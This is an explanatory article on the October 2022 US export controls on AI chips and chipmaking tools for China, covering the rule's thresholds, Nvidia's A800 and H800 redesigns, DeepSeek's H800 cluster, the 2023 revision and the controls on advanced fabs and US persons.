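# The October 7, 2022 US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment

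## What did the United States announce on October 7, 2022, and why?

The October 7 controls are US restrictions on selling China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), the equipment for making advanced chips, and American help in making such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued them on October 7, 2022, under President Joe Biden. The United States had restricted technology sales to China for decades, but mostly by naming particular buyers or forbidding particular military uses. The new limits on AI chips applied to all buyers in China, civilian as well as military.

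### Licences, lists and foreign-made chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most American goods don't need one, and BIS uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to set which do. The EAR are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter looks up a product on the Commerce Control List to find its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows which controls apply to it. The 2022 rule created several new codes, including 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them and 3B090 for certain chipmaking tools.

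A code only requires exporters to apply for a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse. For most applications under the new codes, BIS adopted a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason to grant them.

Controls can also apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that US officials have specific grounds to think act against American security or foreign policy, and exports to them need a special licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). An end-use control depends on how the item will be used. An exporter who knows that an item will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, even if the same item could go to an ordinary office without one.

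The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without it, the controls would do little about chips, because even Nvidia, the Californian company that leads AI chip design, has its chips made in a fab (a chip factory) in Taiwan. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese fab. No American is party to the sale, but the fab uses American machines, so the chip falls under the EAR and the fab needs a US licence to ship it to China.

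A government would care about these chips in particular because of how developers train large AI models. They run enormous quantities of text or images through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers after each batch. A single chip would take decades to train a big model and usually could not hold it in memory, so developers split the work over hundreds or thousands of chips. After each batch, the chips have to exchange results before any of them can continue. If a chip computes for one second and then waits a second for the others, it sits idle half the time. A good training chip therefore needs fast computing, as a games console does, but also high interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips), which a console has little use for.

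### From private letters to a public rule

The public first heard of the policy from Nvidia, which told its investors in a filing on August 31, 2022, that the government had notified it of a new licence requirement on August 26. Mejia (2022) quotes the filing at length in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. Nvidia now needed a licence to export the A100, on sale since 2020, or its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The requirement also covered any system built around those chips, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 on both peak performance and the speed of data exchange between chips. Officials told Nvidia that they wanted to address the risk of the products reaching a "military end use" or "military end user".

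Trade lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. BIS can use one to impose a licence requirement on a single company when it sees an unacceptable risk of military diversion, but it rarely does, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022).

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) quotes Nvidia's warning that it could lose about $400 million of forecast quarterly sales to China if customers turned down its alternative products or the government refused or delayed licences. That was around 7 percent of the company's total forecast, which SiliconANGLE's *US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and Russia* (2022) puts at $5.9 billion. Nvidia also warned that it might not finish the H100 on time, because it did some of the development in China and had to send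 samples there. By September 1 the government had already authorised the exports needed to continue developing the H100 and allowed Nvidia to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year, but these authorisations did not benefit Chinese customers.

Nvidia's smaller rival AMD received a similar notice. Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022) reported that AMD could no longer ship its top AI chip, the MI250, to China, but believed its MI100 was unaffected. AMD expected no material harm to its business.

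For six weeks, then, the policy existed as letters to individual companies. The October 7 rule made it general and surrounded it with much else. A press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), has a nine-point summary, which boils down to this:

- Exporters need a licence to send China chips above a set computing speed and interconnect bandwidth, or computers that contain them.
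- They need one for many other items if they know that the items will go into a supercomputer in China.
- Two new foreign direct product rules carry these limits to goods made abroad, and another catches a wider range of foreign goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List.
- Certain chipmaking tools need a licence, as does any item under the EAR that is headed for a Chinese fab making advanced chips. So do items for building chipmaking equipment in China.
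- US persons (citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States) need a licence to support such fabs, even with goods that the EAR do not otherwise reach.
- Until April 7, 2023, a temporary general licence let foreign companies keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

The restrictions on chipmaking tools took effect on October 7 and those on US persons on October 12. The restrictions on chips and supercomputers, along with most of the rest of the rule, took effect on October 21. BIS took no public comments before issuing the rule, but invited them until December 12. For chipmaking equipment, it cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, nearly all for advanced chips and the computers containing them.

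### The reasons the government gave

In the rule's preamble, BIS argued that China's armed forces use advanced computing to make faster and more accurate decisions, to plan operations and logistics, and to run autonomous military systems for tasks such as radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said that Chinese weapons designers use advanced computing in their calculations for nuclear weapons and for hypersonic and other missiles, and that the Chinese state uses AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens. BIS also cited China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and the US intelligence agencies' forecast that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

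The evidence for these claims is most specific on supercomputers. In 2015 the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List, saying it had used American processors to build two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which US officials believed were used for "nuclear explosive activities". Further listings in 2019 and 2021 covered organisations involved in the next generation of supercomputers and in supporting the Chinese military. The preamble is much vaguer on AI chips like the A100. BIS states that China uses such systems for military modernisation, but it names no weapon, unit or purchase. There may well be classified evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

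Biden's national security adviser had given a different and larger reason at a technology summit on September 16. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" in export controls, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He argued that this approach no longer suited the times and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

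On a sliding scale, the ceiling on sales to China rises by one generation with each new American generation. Chinese buyers always get old technology, but it keeps improving, and the gap stays about the same. If the goal is instead the largest possible lead, there is no reason to raise the ceiling. A fixed performance threshold serves that goal because the gap widens with every better chip the Americans bring out. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later told The Wire China that the October 7 thresholds matched the state of the art of about early 2020 and froze sales to China at that level. The new goal also has no stopping point, because officials trying to maximise a lead can always find something more to restrict. If they only had to stay two generations ahead, they could check whether they were and leave the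 rest of the trade alone.

Sullivan also argued that the sanctions on Russia that year had shown export controls could be more than a preventive tool. They could be "a new strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries and weakening their forces over time. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he described a belief that he thought had shaped decades of China policy, that Beijing was running the same race a few steps behind and the United States would keep its lead without much effort.

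BIS itself connected the rule to Sullivan's speech. At its public briefing on October 13, the bureau presented the controls as part of a new approach and tied that approach to his phrase about the lead, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

### Why the rule covered all of China

The government cited military-civil fusion to explain why it did not restrict sales to the Chinese military alone. Military-civil fusion is China's strategy of removing the barriers that separate its civilian research and companies from its armed forces and arms industry. BIS argued that this strategy makes it harder to tell which items are for a forbidden use, and so weakens any control that applies only when the seller knows of such a use. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson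 who had already given the same reason for the August letters.

Allen made the fullest version of this argument in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). His main example is the 2015 action against NUDT, which stopped Intel from selling the university its high-end Xeon processors. Direct sales ended, but by Allen's account shell companies kept buying the chips for NUDT, which built new world-leading supercomputers with the latest Xeons. He concluded that the Biden administration had given up trying to separate military from civilian customers, and that if Beijing's policy was to fuse the two, the only realistic way to keep chips from the army was to stop selling them to China.

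Allen is the only source here for the shell-company story, and one failure does not prove that every narrower control must fail. BIS might have put more money into tracing shipments, or licensed sales to large data centres on condition of regular inspection. But licensed civilian sales would have depended on end-use checks, the visits by which American officials confirm that goods are where the buyer promised. Also on October 7, BIS issued a second rule about foreign governments that block these checks. Under the accompanying policy, a company whose government stalls a check for 60 days goes onto a list of unverified parties, and after a further 60-day process it can be added to the Entity List.

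Another argument for the ban over better screening is that a weapons laboratory needs few chips compared with an internet company. Even a screening system that stopped nearly all diversion might let through enough for a military supercomputer.

The Xeon case also counts against the ban, because a shell company that can deceive Intel inside China can set up in another country, buy A100s there and bring them in. American officials had little hope of following a chip once it was legally in China. Under the ban, somebody has to get it across a border first, and other governments can help watch for that. This is an improvement, but it falls short of keeping chips from the army, and the ban also cuts off civilian customers.

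### Was the military the real target?

There were many of those customers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* judged that the restrictions would seriously hurt almost all of China's high-tech companies because they relied on Nvidia's processors for AI and heavy computing. The preamble contains no estimate of what share of such chips ended up with the military.

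China's government did not believe the military explanation. Its foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called the August letters "typical sci-tech hegemony" and accused the United States of using its technological strength to hold back developing countries (Science and Technology Daily, 2022). The day after the October rule came out, his colleague Mao Ning likewise accused Washington of abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" (AP, *China lashes out at latest US export controls on chips*, 2022). Experts in the state-owned China Daily (2022) described a systematic push to contain China's technological rise.

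American trade lawyers read the rule much as Beijing did, and their reading is more telling because they had clients to advise and no stake in the propaganda. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) predicted damage to China's chip and supercomputer industries and added that this was "clearly the point". Gibson Dunn's *US New Export Controls on China for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) called the combined changes "an effective embargo". Allen, who supported the logic of the policy, wrote of "strangling with an intent to kill".

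The text of the rule supports them. Where BIS discusses AI and supercomputers, it is careful to object only to uses that threaten American interests. Where it turns to chipmaking the qualification drops away, and China's ability to produce advanced chips at home becomes contrary to US national security in itself. The treatment of foreign owners is odd too, if the concern was only that Chinese companies must serve the Chinese army. BIS promised to consider applications for chipmaking equipment case by case when an American or allied company owned the fab. It made no such promise for AI chips, and CSIS noted that even an American company running a data centre in China could no longer buy them. (One can defend this, since a data centre can rent computing power to anybody, whoever owns the building.)

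The military case explains why BIS wanted controls, and military-civil fusion explains much of why they covered the whole country. Sullivan's speech explains what neither of those does, which is why the United States would try to push back Chinese chipmaking as such. If AI and advanced chips underlie both economic and military strength, then a civilian Chinese AI industry is itself part of what the United States wants to stay ahead of, and the harm to civilian buyers is deliberate. On this point the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described much the same policy, but disagreed over whether it was legitimate.

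Beijing's account overstates the scale of the controls. Allen told The Wire China that the restricted chips made up about 1 percent of the global semiconductor market by sales. Chinese companies could still buy nearly every other kind of chip, including powerful processors for single machines such as games consoles. A government trying to hold back Chinese technology in general would have restricted far more chips.

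## Which chips were restricted, and how did Nvidia keep selling to China?

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing its chips' data exchange without reducing their calculating speed.

### The two tests in ECCN 3A090

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

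- It has, or a user could program it to have, a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more to and from other chips. The figure adds up both directions and all connections, but leaves out volatile memory.
- Its speed in TOPS, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, comes to 4,800 or more.

Volatile memory is working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. BIS had to exclude memory traffic because chips read their own memory much faster than they exchange data with each other. The A800, which Nvidia would soon make for China, has a memory bandwidth of about 2,000 GB/s, according to *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips. If memory traffic had counted, almost every kind of powerful chip would have met the first condition.

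The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Halving it usually doubles the chip's speed, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this difference. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so the product, with speed measured in trillions, is 4,992 in both cases. If a chip's products differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

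BIS used the maximum speed that a chip's maker claims in a manual or brochure, excluding any gain from sparsity. Sparsity is a shortcut in recent Nvidia chips that can double their speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. If BIS had accepted the doubled figures, the rule would have covered chips half as fast as BIS intended.

Both thresholds are close to the A100's specifications. Its transfer rate is exactly at the 600 GB/s threshold, and its computing score is 4 percent above the other threshold. The US government had already used the A100 as the benchmark in its August letters to Nvidia.

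A restriction on every chip above 4,800 would have covered chips for video games, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. The transfer test helped separate these from data-centre chips, because large training runs depend on fast links between chips and gaming has little use for them. When BIS later dropped the test, the RTX 4090 came under control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

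BIS's threshold allowed any link below 600 GB/s, however many chips the buyer joined together. This made it a much weaker way to prevent training than a limit designed for that purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches such a limit, in which chips would sit in small groups and the links between groups would be slow enough to make a large training run take, for example, 100 times as long.

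### The A800 and the H800

The table applies the two tests to four Nvidia chips. The speeds for the A100 and H100 follow from figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Multiplied by 16 | Transfer rate between chips | Licence needed under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
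| H100 | about 990 | about 15,840 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 990 | about 15,840 | 400 GB/s | No |

The H800's computing score was more than three times the restrictions' threshold, but BIS did not require a licence for it because its link to other chips was too slow for the rule to cover it.

The A800 became public in November 2022, when Reuters found Chinese server makers advertising it. One of them had previously promoted the same product with the A100. Lee reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Nvidia then confirmed it was offering the A800 to Chinese customers as an alternative and said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. That assurance mattered because 3A090 also covers chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department.

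Nvidia also said that production of the A800 had begun in the third quarter. Its fiscal third quarter ended in October, so production began within weeks of the rule at the latest, and perhaps before it. This early start makes sense because Nvidia already knew from the August letters which two properties mattered, and the A800 was hardly a new design. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that it looked like a repackaged A100, though he considered the slower link a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

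The October rule would also have allowed an A100 with its full 600 GB/s link and about 4 percent less computing speed, which would have weakened the chip even less than cutting the link. Nvidia may have avoided this option because the August letters covered any chip that roughly matched the A100, and a chip 4 percent slower arguably does. For the H100, cutting the link was clearly the better choice, because keeping the full link would have meant giving up about 70 percent of its computing speed.

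Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. Scientists use these numbers for precise simulations, but AI training hardly needs them. The slower link was already enough to satisfy 3A090, so Nvidia must have had another reason for this cut. An older control on whole computers and the new rule on supercomputers both measured 64-bit speed.

### Foreign-made chips and supercomputers

BIS backed up the chip thresholds with two further rules. One, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, applied the 3A090 thresholds to foreign-made chips if the seller knew they were going to China, even inside another product.

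A Chinese company that used American software to design such a chip also needed a US licence to send the production files to a fab abroad. According to CSET, fabs lack the technology to tell from the files whether a chip exceeds the thresholds, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. BIS offered a model certificate for customers to sign.

This rule stopped Chinese companies from having their own version of the A100 made in Taiwan, but it did not block the A800 because it used the same thresholds. A Chinese designer could also order a chip like the A800, with full computing speed and a slower link, unless the designer was one of the 28 Entity List companies that faced wider limits.

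The supercomputer rule could apply even to chips below the thresholds. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a hall 65 feet square and 10 feet high. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

The licence requirement for such machines covered chips with as little as 8 TOPS or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s, so it easily included the A800 and H800. BIS allowed no licence exceptions and would normally refuse an application.

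The rule applies only if the exporter knows where the chip will end up, which can be hard to know. One company told BIS that a Chinese customer could start with a computer below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it expected sellers to assess the information they received in the normal course of business, and did not expect a signed statement from every computer user in China.

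### Did DeepSeek's machine break the supercomputer rule?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 language model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that this cluster was "likely in breach" of the supercomputer restrictions. Nellis and Freifeld reported the claim for Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, but gave no calculation to support it. The institute was arguing at the time for a ban on another Nvidia chip, the H20.

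The calculation is easy from Nvidia's specifications, but the result depends on which of the chip's processing units one counts. An H800 has both ordinary processing units and tensor cores. The tensor cores multiply whole grids of numbers at once and perform most of the computation in AI.

| Way of counting | Teraflops per H800 | Petaflops for 2,048 chips | Limit in petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | about 1 | about 2 | 100 |
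| 32-bit, ordinary units | about 67 | about 137 | 200 |
| 32-bit, tensor cores | about 495 | about 1,014 | 200 |

The machine is far below the 64-bit limit because of Nvidia's extra cut. It is moderately below the 32-bit limit on its ordinary units, but five times over it on its tensor cores. However, tensor cores do not do full 32-bit arithmetic. They use a format called TF32, which takes in 32-bit numbers and drops some of the digits before multiplying. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the two formats as the same for simplicity, which is fine for a study of chip progress but doesn't settle whether TF32 performance legally counts toward the 32-bit limit.

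The rule's wording tends to support counting the tensor cores, since the definition refers to maximum theoretical capacity. For single chips, BIS takes the bit length from the longest input or output of an operation, which for TF32 is 32 bits. The size condition would not have helped DeepSeek either, since 2,048 chips fill only 256 servers and the limit allows more than 160 cubic feet for each.

Nvidia sold H800s to China openly until BIS changed the thresholds, which is evidence against this reading. If tensor cores count, about 400 H800s make a supercomputer, and any Chinese company seriously training large models would have needed one. Either officials did not read the definition this way or they did not enforce it.

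DeepSeek's machine was therefore probably a supercomputer under the definition, but that alone does not mean anyone broke the rules. BIS forbade knowingly supplying parts for a supercomputer without a licence, but it did not forbid owning one. The Reuters report contains no evidence of what the sellers knew.

DeepSeek's engineers write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. They do not name the constraints, which could be the supercomputer rule or the difficulty of buying more chips.

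### How much did the slower link matter?

The same paper is the best available account of working with the H800. DeepSeek adapted to the chip's slower link mainly by avoiding tensor parallelism during training, because it was inefficient on the H800. In this method, several chips share each large multiplication and then swap partial results at every layer of the model, which requires very fast links. DeepSeek still used it selectively for running the finished model.

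The engineers divided the work in ways that need less traffic between chips. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for any one piece of text. It has 671 billion internal numbers but uses 37 billion at a time. Each piece of text goes to 8 of 256 experts, which are spread across different chips, and to one more expert that processes every piece.

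If those eight experts are on eight different servers, the data has to cross the network between servers eight times. DeepSeek's software therefore limited each piece of text to experts on at most four servers. The data crossed the network once per server, and the chips in that server passed it to each other over faster links. The engineers also scheduled chips to calculate on one batch while the data for another was in transit. They gave each server of eight chips eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.

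Zhao and colleagues report that communication occupied up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks during training. The export rule was not responsible for all of this, because much of the work consists of moving data between the network and the links inside a server, which an H100 would also have to do. Nvidia had slowed the links inside the server, but they were still about four times as fast as each chip's connection to the network.

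DeepSeek didn't train the same model on H100s for comparison, so the paper cannot show how much the slower link added to training time and expense. It does show that good engineers could work around the slower link. A team that couldn't write its own communication software might have lost much more time and money.

The limit might also have hurt more over time. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a model like V3 could in theory produce at most about 67 tokens (word fragments) a second with the network cards they had, and about 1,200 with a newer Nvidia system that connects 72 chips at 900 GB/s in each direction. The calculation is untested, but it suggests that a fixed limit on link speed would have become a serious handicap for running models, whatever its effect on training in 2023.

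### The October 2023 repair

BIS did not wait to find out. On October 17, 2023, it removed the transfer test altogether, as it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). In the new rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It cited press reports, public comments and intelligence, but published no measurements. DeepSeek's later experience fits the judgement well enough. (Oddly, one of BIS's replies to public comments in the same document states that it kept the transfer test, which is nowhere in the new thresholds.)

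Without that test, a computing score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data-centre chip, which put both the A800 and the H800 under control. BIS kept almost the same score but renamed it "total processing performance" and defined it more carefully, because companies had complained that there was no agreed definition of an operation.

BIS also began restricting chips based on their "performance density", to stop buyers from using more, smaller chips instead. Performance density is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

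The A100, for example, measures about 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half and sold two small chips, each would score 2,496, well under 4,800. But each would also have half the area, so the density would still be 6.04 and both would need a licence. To get under the density limit, a designer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive. Older data-centre chips are less dense, and BIS did not want to restrict them.

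Exporters of data-centre chips somewhat below these limits had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a full licence. Because link speed no longer separated gaming chips from data-centre chips, BIS instead exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as they scored under 4,800. Gaming chips that scored higher, such as the RTX 4090, needed only the notification.

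The 2022 rule was easy to design around because it restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a chip that failed whichever one mattered less to its customers. Under the 2023 rule, a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either limit, so a designer has to stay below both and give up computing power. That is a real improvement, but companies can still design chips just below the published limits, as Nvidia soon did with the H20. BIS also no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast ones.

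BIS could have used a vaguer standard, like the one in the August letters, which covered any chip roughly equal to the A100. A designer can't plan a chip to fall just below such a standard, but an exporter can't be sure of complying with it either, and would have to ask BIS about every new chip. With exact thresholds, companies know which chips they can export, but BIS has to keep updating the thresholds. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. The first update took just over a year, and in the meantime Nvidia sold China the A800 and then the H800.

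## How did the rule restrict chipmaking inside China?

Limits on buying Nvidia's chips would achieve little in the long run if Chinese fabs could make equally good ones, so the October rule also restricted chipmaking. The first layer of restrictions covered a short list of American machines, the second covered anything under the EAR that was headed for an advanced fab, and the third covered Americans who worked with foreign machines.

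### The listed tools

ECCN 3B090 listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment, machines that add very thin layers of material to a silicon wafer. Exporters now needed a licence to sell these machines to any buyer in China, whatever the buyer meant to make. The requirement also covered specially designed parts for the machines, and the software and technical knowledge for building them.

Most of the entries concern the metal inside a chip. Holes filled with metal connect the transistors to the wiring above them. On an advanced chip, these holes are so narrow that the metal can close over the top before the bottom has filled, leaving a gap that makes it harder for current to pass. One entry covers machines that fill such holes with tungsten or cobalt from the bottom up and leave no gap wider than 3 nm. Another covers machines that deposit the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor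 switches on.

Kendler (2022) said in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of BIS's public briefing, that the listed tools were "only produced in the United States". This explains why the list contains no lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the wafer, even though they are probably the hardest chipmaking tools to replace. The most advanced ones come only from the Dutch company ASML, and an older international agreement already restricted them. For 3B090, BIS picked machines that it could cut off without any other government's help. It expected only about 50 licence applications a year for them.

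### Anything for an advanced fab

The second layer, an end-use control in section 744.23 of the EAR, ignores what the item is. An exporter needs a licence for anything under the EAR, from an etching machine to a box of screws, if the exporter knows that it will be used for developing or producing chips at an advanced fab in China. A fab counts as advanced if it makes any of these:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16/14 nm process node or below, or with non-planar transistors
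- NAND memory chips with 128 layers or more
- DRAM chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less

In a planar transistor, the current runs along the surface of the silicon. Non-planar designs raise the current's path into a fin or thin ribbon so the electrode that switches it can surround it on several sides, which reduces leakage. NAND memory keeps a phone's data when the power is off, and its makers increase capacity by stacking memory cells in layers. DRAM is a computer's working memory. Its half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's repeating pattern.

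The China Project's late October 2022 analysis, *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same*, matched each of these thresholds to a Chinese company: SMIC for logic, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) for NAND and CXMT for DRAM. All three were already producing at the restricted levels, so the rule threatened their existing factories as well as plans for better ones.

CXMT apparently avoided the restrictions by recalculating its chips' features so that they fell on the permitted side of the 2022 threshold, according to reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia, by contrast, had to slow down a chip to comply.

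The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the test to each building separately. According to its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), the control covers a whole building if it contains both a restricted and an unrestricted production line. The control does not cover a neighbouring building on the same campus that makes only 28 nm chips, though the seller has to check where the goods will end up. It also does not cover plants that only package or test finished chips.

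BIS requires a licence to sell listed production equipment, materials, software or technology to a Chinese fab even if the seller doesn't know whether the fab makes advanced chips. This prevents sellers of products specific to chipmaking from avoiding the control by not asking. Sellers of ordinary goods, such as screws, don't need a licence if they lack that knowledge.

BIS also tried to hold back China's own equipment makers, which Chinese fabs would turn to if they couldn't buy American machines. Exporters need a licence for any item under the EAR that they know will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, however basic that equipment is. The codes the control refers to include air filters for clean rooms and lithography machines that print features just under 2,500 nm across, a size that leading chipmakers moved past in the 1980s. Such products seem to have little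 to do with advanced chips, unless the aim was to keep China from having a toolmaking industry that could later make more advanced equipment.

BIS expected about 25 licence applications a year under the fab and toolmaker controls combined. It allowed no licence exceptions and reviewed nearly all applications under a presumption of denial. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, explains that applicants can overcome this presumption with enough justification and evidence.

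### Americans working with foreign machines

If a European company builds a machine at home with little enough American content, the machine is not subject to the EAR, so neither of the first two layers applies to it. But the engineer who repairs it may well be American, and the US government can regulate that engineer through the rule on US persons in section 744.6 of the EAR. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), written for American chip companies, described the October measures as "novel and complex unilateral" controls, a description that fits the US persons rule best.

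Under this rule, a US person needs a licence to ship foreign items to an advanced fab in China for use in chipmaking, to help someone else ship them, or to service them there. If the person doesn't know what the fab makes, the requirement still applies to items of the kinds listed for chipmaking. It applies to foreign machines that match the descriptions in 3B090 whoever the Chinese customer is. The term "US person" includes anyone in the United States, so a Dutch manager who approves a restricted shipment while visiting California needs a licence, but would not need one at home.

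The legal basis for these restrictions is a set of controls on weapons of mass destruction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides for controls on US persons' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and a few other things such as foreign military intelligence services. The list does not include chips. The existing controls also generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to one of these uses, and an engineer who repairs a machine at a memory fab normally has no such knowledge.

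BIS got around this by using its existing power to inform US persons that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" support for such weapons. It can do so by letter or by a published notice to everyone. The August letters to Nvidia were individual notices of a similar type, but this time BIS notified every US person at once.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified this by pointing again to China's military-civil fusion, which makes it hard for an engineer to tell whether a fab's products go to the armed forces. It also argued that weapons designers need a lot of data storage as well as fast chips to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. BIS therefore based the licence requirement on the kind of chips the fab makes, so it applies even when the engineer cannot determine their end use.

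This argument is easier to accept for fast processors than for flash memory, which mostly goes into products like phones and laptops. Apple had been planning to use YMTC as a supplier but dropped it that October. BIS could reply that flash memory meets the low standard set by "could involve", but a great many civilian factories would also count as supporting nuclear weapons under that standard.

The rule was new in applying export controls on people to routine work in commercial factories. The weapons controls already applied to people, so Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, was not quite right to call this the first time that export controls on China had extended to them.

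### One engineer at two fabs

Suppose an American engineer working for a European toolmaker travels to China to repair one of its machines at a Chinese-owned fab that makes 128-layer NAND. The machine is not subject to the EAR. Only the third layer covers the repair, because a US person is servicing equipment at an advanced fab, though the second would cover any American spare part the engineer brought. The engineer needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. A German colleague without a green card could do the same repair without a licence.

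If the engineer knew that the fab made only 64-layer memory, no licence would be needed unless the machine fell under 3B090. If the engineer did not know what the fab made, a licence would be needed, as for the advanced fab, because the machine is chipmaking equipment.

If the same job were at a fab in China owned by a South Korean company and making the same 128-layer memory, the engineer would still need a licence, but there would be no presumption of denial. BIS judges applications case by case if the fab's owner has its headquarters in the United States or a partner country. It considers the level of technology, the fab's customers and its plans for complying with the rules. According to GAO, BIS has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, which could be too long for a fab with a broken machine.

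### The withdrawal of American staff

The rule on US persons took effect on October 12. That week, three large American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, were withdrawing employees from YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. ASML told its American employees, including green card holders, not to serve customers in China "directly or indirectly" until further notice. The company was still working out which fabs the restriction affected, according to its internal memo, which Pan, Cao and Qu quote in *Tech war*. Thubron reports in *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* that YMTC itself asked US citizens and green card holders to leave.

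Bloomberg cautioned that the American companies might have left YMTC because of a separate restriction. On October 7, BIS had also put YMTC on its list of unverified parties, which restricts the company's purchases of American technology. But that listing cannot explain ASML's instruction, which covered all of China, or why American toolmakers, according to The China Project, pulled their support staff from virtually all the Chinese fabs they served, including those of SMIC and CXMT.

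A toolmaker's employees do more than install the machines. They maintain them, update their software and help the customer adjust the manufacturing process. A fab can stockpile spare parts, and one of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some production lines running that way, but it cannot stockpile engineers. An industry executive told The China Project that a company like YMTC could last three months at most without the toolmakers' updates. (YMTC outlived that estimate by years.)

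The toolmakers probably withdrew from more fabs than the rule required. BIS defined a level of technology but did not publish a list of the fabs that reached it, and an official said it would not. Each company had to find out which of its customers were covered, and not knowing did not exempt it from the rule. A public list would have prevented a lot of confusion, but BIS would have had to update it constantly as fabs improved, and Chinese companies could have moved advanced work to unlisted fabs.

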